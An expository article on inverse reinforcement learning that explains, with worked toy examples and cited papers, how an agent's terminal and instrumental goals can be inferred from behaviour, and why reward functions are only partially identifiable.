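# Inferring an agent's ultimate goals from limited behaviour, and whether learned models of others' values make AI safer

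## The problem of getting from what an agent does to what it wants

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent and the observer may each be a person or a machine. The task is difficult even when the choices are ordinary. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine a woman named Alice whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may much prefer ice cream but choose vegetables because she believes they are better for her health. The assistant sees the same choice in both cases, but it should cook vegetables more often in the first and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

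If Alice eats vegetables for her health, eating them is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent wants because it leads to something else it wants. Her health is a *terminal goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses an example from chess, in which a player may go after the opponent's queen in game after game while caring only about winning. An observer who concluded that the player loves capturing queens would describe the play quite well but mistake an instrumental goal for a terminal one.

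One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to see which changes when the agent's beliefs change. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants to save her life, and English uses the same verb for both. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but he would want to save her life as much as before. Alice's act could come from either of two goals, but people who share a goal can also act differently. Two people who both want less crime will vote on opposite sides of a gun ban if they disagree about whether it would reduce crime.

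A person can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page on reasoning about value, gives the example of a person who wants to own a dog for its own sake and also for company. Alice may well like vegetables a little and care about her health a lot. The assistant would then need to know how much each matters to her, and it would be a mistake to pick one explanation over the other.

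### Rewards, values and one lunch

Researchers mostly state the problem in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They usually model an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state* and picks an *action*, and the two together determine the probability of each next state. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is in itself, and formally represents the agent's terminal goals. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, so a state can have a high value as a means to later reward as well as for its own reward. This total usually gives less weight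 to later rewards, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Alice's lunch is small enough to write out in full, with invented numbers. She starts in one state, at the counter. Vegetables lead to an afternoon in which she feels well, ice cream leads to a sluggish one, and there the example stops. With so few steps γ can simply be 1. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| | Alice likes vegetables | Alice eats for her health |
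|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating vegetables | 2 | −1 |
| Reward for eating ice cream | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for feeling well all afternoon | 0 | 4 |
| Reward for a sluggish afternoon | 0 | 0 |
| **Q of choosing vegetables** | **2** | **3** |
| **Q of choosing ice cream** | **0** | **1** |

The bottom rows hold the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. In symbols, with R for reward, V for the best achievable value, s′ for the next state and E for an average over chance outcomes:

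Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The health-minded Alice gets a reward of -1 while eating vegetables and 4 in the afternoon, so eating them has a Q-value of 3. This is the highest Q-value on the menu, even though the immediate reward is negative. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between utility, which belongs to outcomes, and expected utility, which belongs to actions. If the sister survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, and her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, then giving the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9, although the injection has no value in itself.

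### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a version of IRL in which an unknown reward function has given rise to a policy, and an observer who sees the policy must find a reward function as similar as possible to the original. This observer has more information than most real ones, because a policy covers every situation the agent could meet. Real observers tend to see only a few *trajectories*, which are sequences of states with the actions the agent took in them.

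Behaviour by itself gets the observer nowhere. If Alice might be choosing at random, or picking the worst lunch on purpose, her vegetables are compatible with any tastes whatever. The observer therefore needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's reward function produces its actions. The simplest one is that the agent always takes a best action. But people slip, and under that assumption a single slip would rule out the true reward function. The common repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

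P(a | s) ∝ exp( βQ(s, a) )

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the available actions gives the actual probabilities. The positive number β sets how closely the agent's choices follow Q. The agent picks almost at random when β is near zero and approaches a perfect optimiser as β grows. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, but unlike temperature in physics, a higher β means less noise.) Only differences in Q matter, because the odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in Q between them). The agent therefore often picks the worse of two nearly equal actions, but rarely picks a much worse one.

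Alice's gap is 2 under both reward functions, so both predict that she takes the vegetables about 88% of the time with β at 1, and about 98% with β at 2. An observer could watch her at this counter for ten years without learning which function is right. The two would predict different choices if the ice cream were replaced with one that tastes the same and leaves her feeling well. If Alice likes vegetables, she would still take them 88% of the time with β at 1. If she eats for her health, she would take the new ice cream, also 88% of the time, because its reward is 5 and the vegetables' is 3.

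The observer can therefore get only a set of candidate reward functions from the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the feasible set: all the reward functions equally compatible with the feedback. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. One candidate, mentioned by Arora and Doshi (2021) in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, is the reward function that is zero everywhere. An observer who assumes perfect optimality cannot exclude it, because every choice is optimal for an agent that cares about nothing. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can exclude it, given enough observed lunches, because an indifferent Alice would split her choices evenly. But this assumption introduces a new ambiguity. Doubling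 every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the observer cannot tell a careless Alice with strong tastes from a careful Alice with mild ones.

The behavioural model also has to get the agent's beliefs right, because Q depends on where actions actually lead, while the agent acts on where it *thinks* they lead. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person comparing two short paths of a robot that is meant to reach a treasure on a grid. One path goes left, into a dead end. The person prefers it because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. An observer who knows the grid and assumes the person does too will infer a large reward at the left edge, where there is nothing the person wants. This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the observer's assumptions and how the observed agent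 really works. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove it entirely for humans, since a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

### Where the problem came from

Economists faced a version of this problem sixty years before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference, which *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) surveys. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she not reveal the opposite preference on another day. He assumed that the economist could observe her whole demand function, meaning what she would buy at any prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat studied the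 more realistic case of a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which some utility function fits the list. Roughly, her choices must not form a cycle in which she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Afriat's theorem also contains an early ambiguity result. If a shopper's purchases fit a utility function under which the shopper could always become a little better off, they fit equally well a function in which more is always better and returns diminish. Purchases at ordinary fixed prices can therefore never show that a shopper's real preferences lack those two properties.

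In engineering, Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. AI researchers took up a version that Stuart Russell stated in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Arora and Doshi recount two of his reasons for inferring reward functions. The first is that reward functions for people and animals are hard to write down, so anyone who wants a computational model of their behaviour would do better to infer them. The second is that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function may still apply. Alice's new ice cream is such a change, and a machine that had only copied "take the vegetables" would keep taking them, whichever Alice it had copied.

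Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem as a Markov decision process. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, found that it was large, and called this the problem of degeneracy. To choose within the set, they proposed a rule of thumb, which was to prefer a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, and they gave algorithms to apply it. In the basic economic theory behind Samuelson's shopper, a purchase is simply a choice among bundles. In a Markov decision process, actions have consequences that unfold over several steps, so an agent can do something only because of what it leads to later. This matters particularly for the study of ultimate goals, because the mathematics can now represent the difference between a means and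 an end.

### Who wants to know, and why

People use goal inference for at least three purposes, and the purposes differ in how much accuracy they need.

In an early success for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), according to Arora and Doshi, researchers used recorded data to learn an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of remote-controlled helicopter flight, then trained the helicopter on the resulting reward function to perform advanced manoeuvres. The helicopter could adopt these preferences as its own, and it hardly mattered whether they were really the operator's. Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as they help the machine copy the behaviour. An assistant, however, needs to know what the person is really after. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative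 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that watches people in the morning and correctly infers a desire for coffee. The robot should want the person to have coffee rather than want coffee itself.

An agent may also model another agent to predict what it will do. A self-driving car merging onto a motorway has to anticipate the car already in the lane, and Arora and Doshi list similar work on the routes of taxis and the movements of pedestrians. In such cases a wrong reward function can still predict behaviour well as long as conditions don't change, just as both reward functions for Alice predicted the same lunches. They also list an adversarial application, in which a learner infers the preferences and route of patrolling guards to get past them.

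People trying to work out what an AI system wants have some advantages over Alice's assistant. They can run the system repeatedly in situations they choose, and its developers know what reward they used in training. But knowing the reward doesn't settle what the system wants, because a system trained on one reward may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with it. The system also may not have an ultimate goal at all. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek write in *Terminal Value*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that the concept does not usefully apply to all AIs, and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. IRL will return a reward function even for a system with no ultimate goal, because it only fits a reward function to the data.

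Inferring an agent's goal does not necessarily make anyone safer. The better the intruder understands what the guards on patrol want, the worse for the guards. *Value learning*, the design of AI systems that learn what people value and act on it, therefore has to show both that values can be inferred and that inferring them makes people safer. In the proposal of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has a fixed objective from the start, to maximise reward for the human, and learning about the human helps it do that. Its good intention comes from the objective, and under a different objective the same knowledge would make it better at something else. A robot with the right objective can still do harm through a wrong inference, for instance by serving Alice vegetables every night when she can barely stand to eat them. But it may be able to avoid this without knowing exactly what she values,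 because if it knows that its evidence fits two different accounts of what she wants, it can ask her.

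## How goals are estimated from a few observations

The main methods of inverse reinforcement learning differ mostly in the assumption they add to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Some use a rule to pick one reward function, while others give every candidate a probability. Probabilities suit an observer who has seen only a few actions, because they also show how uncertain the observer still is.

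### The widest margin

The rule of thumb in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* favours reward functions with wide margins. In each state, the *margin* is the Q-value of the observed action, a*, minus the Q-value of the best alternative. The method adds up the margins and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

maximise Σ_s [ Q(s, a*) − max_{a≠a*} Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

The penalty, weighted by λ, favours reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the size of rewards, because otherwise an observer could widen the margins without limit by scaling up the rewards. The all-zero reward function has no margin and scores zero.

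Both of Alice's reward functions from the lunch table have a margin of 2. The absolute values of the rewards add up to 2 if she likes vegetables and to 6 if she eats for her health, so the penalty favours the first. This has little to do with what Alice wants, since a third reward function, with 2 for feeling well and nothing for the food itself, would tie with the first.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea work from a limited number of demonstrations. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features φ(s) might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and the observer has to find the weights w. The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

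μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ]

The observer estimates the expert's totals by averaging over the demonstrations. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage larger than some small ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has almost the same totals as the expert, so it does almost as well under any weights, including the true ones.

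That guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. They tested it in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm imitated all five. Two of the demonstrations had the same collision rate. In one, the driver kept coming back from the roadside to hit cars in the right lane, and in the other he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. For the first style, the weight on collisions was 0.11, the largest of the six weights listed. For the second, it was 0.01, while the weight on being in the middle lane was 0.81. The weights therefore distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

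### Maximum entropy

Matching features still leaves a choice, because many mixtures of policies can collect the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistical physics. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Among all the distributions over paths that match the observed features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. If actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form:

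P(path) = exp( θ·f ) / Z

Here f holds the feature totals along the path, θ the reward weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. To fit θ, a program raises the weight of any feature whose total is higher on real drivers' paths than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any whose total is lower, until the predicted and observed totals match.

The maximum entropy formula resembles Boltzmann rationality, but it scores whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. At the first junction, one road goes straight there and the other later splits in two. A driver who makes a Boltzmann choice at every junction takes the direct road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues object to the junction-by-junction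 model because it can give equally good routes different probabilities, and because the best route may not be the most likely one. They fitted both models to trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 other trips, where the difference was small. The most likely route under maximum entropy covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

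Where chance affects the outcome of actions, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. Its successor, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, goes back to choosing one action at a time but computes future value differently:

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

This V is higher when several good options lie ahead, so the agent is twice as likely to take the road that later splits in two as the direct one. Each of the three routes again has a probability of one third. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular formulation of IRL.

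### Three steps down a corridor

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information for a single answer, and computed a probability for every reward function instead. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that the reward function gives to the observed actions:

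P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

The product has one factor for each observed action, and each factor is a Boltzmann probability, as in the example of Alice at the lunch counter. The result is the *posterior*. Cognitive scientists call this calculation inverse planning and use it to model how people infer one another's goals.

For example, an agent might be walking along a corridor with goal A to the left and goal B to the right. Stepping toward the goal it wants has a Q-value 1 higher than stepping away from it. With β at 1, the agent steps left with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, if it wants A, and about 0.27 if it wants B. Each observed step left therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e, about 2.7.

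Now add a third goal, D, which lies beyond A and predicts the same steps. The table starts from equal priors in both cases.

| Steps left | A, if only A and B are possible | B | A, if D is possible too | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

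Three steps almost rule out B. They do not help distinguish A from D, and more steps toward A would not either, because both goals give each of these steps the same probability. The observer has to wait until the agent reaches A. Suppose that stopping there is better by 1 for an agent that wants A, and walking on is better by 1 for an agent that wants D. If the agent walks on, that step makes D 2.7 times as likely as A.

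The figure of 0.95 depends on the observer's assumptions. If B had initially been nine times as likely as A, three steps left would raise the probability of A to only 0.69. If β were 2, each step would count double, and the probability of A would reach 0.98 after two steps. The figure also requires each step to be separate evidence, which Ramachandran and Amir get by assuming that the agent's policy does not depend on its earlier actions. But people often decide once and then keep walking, in which case the three steps reflect one decision and the probability of A should be 0.73.

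There are usually infinitely many candidate reward functions, too many to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program therefore uses a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends more time where the posterior is high, and it averages the functions it visits to estimate the posterior mean. They also proved that the policy that is optimal for this mean reward has the smallest expected loss.

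The Bayesian view also explains the earlier penalty on large rewards as a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero. If the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under that prior.

### Asking people to choose

All these methods need someone to behave in the way the observer wants to understand, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people pairs of video clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They modelled the answers with a logistic formula:

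P(clip 1 preferred) = exp( Σr̂ over clip 1 ) / [ exp( Σr̂ over clip 1 ) + exp( Σr̂ over clip 2 ) ]

A neural network supplies r̂, the estimated reward at each moment, and the sums run over the moments of a clip. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Meanwhile, a second network learns to collect the estimated reward, and its attempts provide the next clips. The formula is the same as for Alice's lunch, with β set to 1 and clips in place of lunch options, so if one clip's total estimated reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person chooses it is 88%.

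Under the plain formula, mistakes are extremely rare when one clip is much better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the question is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so no single answer can shift the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 19. With a few hundred answers, this keeps one mistaken answer from outweighing many correct ones.

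Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons between clips per task for simulated robots, and people typically took three to five seconds over each one. New behaviours such as the backflip needed about an hour of someone's time. To learn from so few comparisons, they assumed that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it. This assumption fails when someone prefers a clip because it ends in a promising place, so Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a version that adds the value of the final state to each clip's score.

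### Getting more out of each observation

The observer in the corridor needed only three steps partly because there were two candidates. But a much longer list need not require many more steps. If every step made the true goal e times as likely relative to each of its rivals, reaching 95% would take three steps with two candidates and ten with a thousand. The more serious problems are rivals like D, which no step provides evidence against, and leaving the true goal off the list. The probabilities add up to one whether or not the list includes the true goal, so an observer who has left it out can become very confident in a wrong one.

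The forum post *Goal completion* gives the example of a rocket that has to dock at a space station. Accelerating by 2 makes some passengers uncomfortable and accelerating by 3 kills some, so the human pilots never go above 1. An observer who knows only that the pilots want to dock quickly cannot explain why they don't accelerate by 2 and arrive three turns sooner, so it has to guess the missing feature. Inventing a separate feature for every combination of situation and action would explain the pilots' behaviour perfectly but probably fail badly anywhere else. Choosing from a short list of plausible features that includes "accelerates by 2" solves this problem, but the observer still can't tell whether 2 or 3 is worse, because the pilots use neither. The post suggests telling the observer part of the goal, such as how discomfort trades off against death, or showing it an emergency in which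 the pilots have good reason to hurry.

**Learned priors.** An observer can also learn from earlier tasks which goals are likely. Ziebart and colleagues used past trips as a prior to predict which of five destinations a driver was heading for after seeing only part of the route. In one case the driver had set off west, which made the three eastern destinations improbable, so the choice between the two western ones depended mostly on the prior. The same happens in the corridor example when two goals predict the same steps. If four in five past walkers wanted A and the rest wanted D, the odds are still four to one after three steps to the left. In the general approach, which researchers call meta-IRL, a system learns what the goals in many related tasks have in common and starts each new task from there. It needs much less data when the new agent resembles the old ones, but an agent with an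 unusual goal will look ordinary until it does something that the usual goals make unlikely.

**A single snapshot.** Sometimes an observer need not see any behaviour at all. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that arrives in a room where someone has been living and finds a fragile vase in the middle of the floor, unbroken. Most ways of crossing the room would have broken it, so the person probably cares about vases. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to what it sees:

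P(state now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over every past that ends in this state

Here θ again stands for the reward weights, and the maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each possible past. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses one formalism for snapshots, demonstrations and comparisons. It treats each as a noisy choice guided by reward, and they differ only in the options available to choose from.

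Shah and colleagues gave the robot hand-written features and full knowledge of how its world works. Without these, it could not have distinguished what people had caused from what would have happened anyway. In one of their small simulated worlds, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that the person wanted the train to run and also disliked having batteries around, because either preference would lead to nearly the same scene. The robot correctly kept the train powered. It did worse when a vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot walked through it on the way to its goal.

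The number of possible pasts grows rapidly in larger worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained networks to simulate a person's actions backwards from the present, and used a single state to reproduce a skill in a simulated robot.

An observer who could place the agent anywhere in the corridor would put it at A's door, where one step reveals more about A and D than any amount of walking towards them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. Its learner can ask an expert for demonstrations in several environments, in which the same actions have different effects. It starts by requesting demonstrations from each environment in turn, because a poor early estimate of the reward makes it hard to tell which demonstrations would be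 informative. It then compares what a demonstration in each environment would add with what it already knows, and picks the environment where its knowledge of some part of the reward would grow the most. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

They also proved that the expected loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses with a known degree of randomness. If the observer misjudges that randomness, the guarantee still holds, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

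Christiano and colleagues used a cruder way of choosing questions. They trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random.

### How many observations are enough?

Seeing everything that the expert does already takes a while. Suppose each demonstration has at least a probability p of passing through any given state that the expert ever visits, and there are S such states. By an argument in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the observer will have seen all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after

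N ≥ (1/p) ln(S/δ)

demonstrations. With twenty states, the rarest of which turns up in one demonstration in a hundred, 95% confidence takes about 600. The rare situations account for most of that number, and they are often the ones that would tell two goals apart.

Abbeel and Ng ask for less, namely a policy that scores within ε of the expert's on the true reward. With k features, each between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, their algorithm achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

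m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The proof requires only that the estimated averages of the k features are close to their true values, so the number of states does not matter. The expert need not be optimal either. For the driving simulator's 15 features, with γ at 0.9, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible score with 95% confidence. Abbeel and Ng reproduced recognisable driving styles from one demonstration each. The bound has to hold for even the hardest problem, and most problems are much easier.

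Recovering the reward itself is harder. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many samples it takes to estimate the whole feasible set of reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour. Their standard is strict. Each member of the true set must lie within ε of some member of the estimated set, and the reverse, at every state, action and time step. They proved that in the worst case any method needs a number of samples of order

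H³SA/ε² × ( ln(1/δ) + S )

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. They also showed that simply sampling everything equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by eight. For a world with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and ε at 0.1, the expression comes to about 33 billion, leaving aside a constant factor that the theorem does not give.

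Their result assumes an expert who always acts optimally and an observer who can start the expert and the environment in any state. An observer who has only recordings is worse off. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports one upper bound for that case, which also includes a factor for how well the recordings cover the situations that matter.

The number is so large mainly because the observer must also learn how the world works. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the observer can learn the whole policy from one query per state and time step. It needs the remaining samples to learn where each action leads. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which rewards depend only on the state, and the expert prefers an action that is slightly more likely to lead to one outcome than to another. An observer who estimates that chance as slightly worse than even will conclude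 that the expert prefers the other outcome. However small the error, the set of compatible reward functions shifts by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer in the corridor avoided this problem because it already knew which way was left and what lay at each end.

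## What behaviour reveals about a competent agent

An observer can rarely pin down a single reward function from an agent's behaviour, even if the observer has unlimited data, knows how the world works and knows that the agent pursues its goal well. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, and the rest matters only when the agent, or a machine that has learned its reward function, faces a new situation.

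### Different rewards, same behaviour

As with Alice's lunches, an observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally cannot rule out that its reward is zero everywhere. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further experiments do not help, because the zero reward function is compatible with any result. No method is guaranteed to recognise an agent that wants nothing, since such an agent may behave exactly like one that wants something.

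Adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the process never ends, because every policy's total rises by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the agent can end the process, the shift does matter, because a bonus for each step gives it a reason to keep going. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, since every policy's total is multiplied by the same number. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

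In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change, called *potential shaping*. It gives each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the rewards accordingly:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets an extra γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the following step. Discounted back to the moment of entry, that loss equals γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over an endless run, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof along these lines, which holds wherever the agent's actions lead.

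Imagine a cat that moves between a cold hall and a warm kitchen, with γ at 0.5. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the kitchen and nothing otherwise. Now set the potential of the hall to 0 and that of the kitchen to 4:

| What the cat does | Reward | Shaping term | New reward | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes to the kitchen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
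| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Goes back to the hall | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Under the new reward function, the cat enjoys entering the kitchen, dislikes being there and dislikes leaving even more. Its best policy is still to go to the kitchen and stay. Both Q-values in the kitchen have fallen by 4, so the difference between them is unchanged. Boltzmann choices depend only on such differences, so the cat's mistakes don't help the observer distinguish the two functions either. With β = 1, the cat leaves the hall 62% of the time and stays in the kitchen 82% of the time under both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a matching result for the Q-function of a maximum causal entropy agent.

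The cat gains nothing by walking in and out to collect the 2 for entering, because it loses 4 one step later, which discounting reduces to 2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop may well give extra reward, but that their discounted sum gives no policy an advantage.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The cat's reward function has four numbers and its policy has two independent probabilities, so two numbers are free, which are the potentials of the hall and the kitchen.

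They also proved that an observer of a maximum causal entropy agent can pick any value function v and find exactly one reward function that fits both v and the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s′) ]

Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are. If the observer sets v to zero everywhere, every action seems to be an end in itself, and its reward reflects how often the agent takes it. Under other choices of v, some of the same actions seem to be means to later rewards. The policy gives the observer no reason to prefer one v to another.

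### The ambiguity left in one environment

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable for the three kinds of agent that most IRL methods assume. They let rewards depend on where an action leads, which creates a second ambiguity. Suppose a door opens onto a garden or a street with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes average 1, and so do rewards of 10 for the garden and −8 for the street, so the agent is equally likely to open the door in either case. Skalse and Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for changes to the rewards that keep this average the same. The term also covers any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

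| Agent | Reward functions the observer cannot tell apart | What the observer can work out in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | How the agent's reward ranks all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy, with known randomness | The same | The same |
| Optimal | All those that make the same actions best | Usually only which policies are best |

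An agent's behaviour reveals the least about its goals when the agent is optimal. To find rewards that explain the behaviour, an observer can choose any value function, set the rewards for the agent's actual choices to produce it, and make every other action worse by any amount. For example, if an optimal commuter always takes the train, an observer can tell that she prefers it to the bus and to walking, but not which of those two she prefers. A noisy commuter would take her second choice more often than her third, so the frequency of each choice would reveal her full ranking.

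The table's last row also assumes that an optimal agent sometimes takes each of the best actions, so that the observer can see ties. The zero reward function then fits only an agent that takes every action. If the agent can break ties arbitrarily, the observer may infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

With that exception, the ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. A machine that finds the best policy for any of the compatible reward functions has also found a best policy for the true one. But this may no longer hold if the machine uses a different discount factor. Suppose the cat became more patient, with γ at 0.9. Under the original reward function, it would still go to the kitchen and collect 1 on every step. Under the shaped one, staying in the kitchen forever would give it a total of −10, far outweighing the 2 it gets for entering, so it would do best to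 stay in the hall.

Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour if the effects of actions change. This can happen when the functions distribute reward differently among an action's possible outcomes but give the same average. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right ends up directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. The other directions slip in the same way. One reward function might give 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent heads right under either function. If the grid stopped being slippery, the agent would head right under the first function and left under the second.

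They proved that any difference between the old world and the new one, even in a single state, is enough to cause this. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. After any such change, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new world is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

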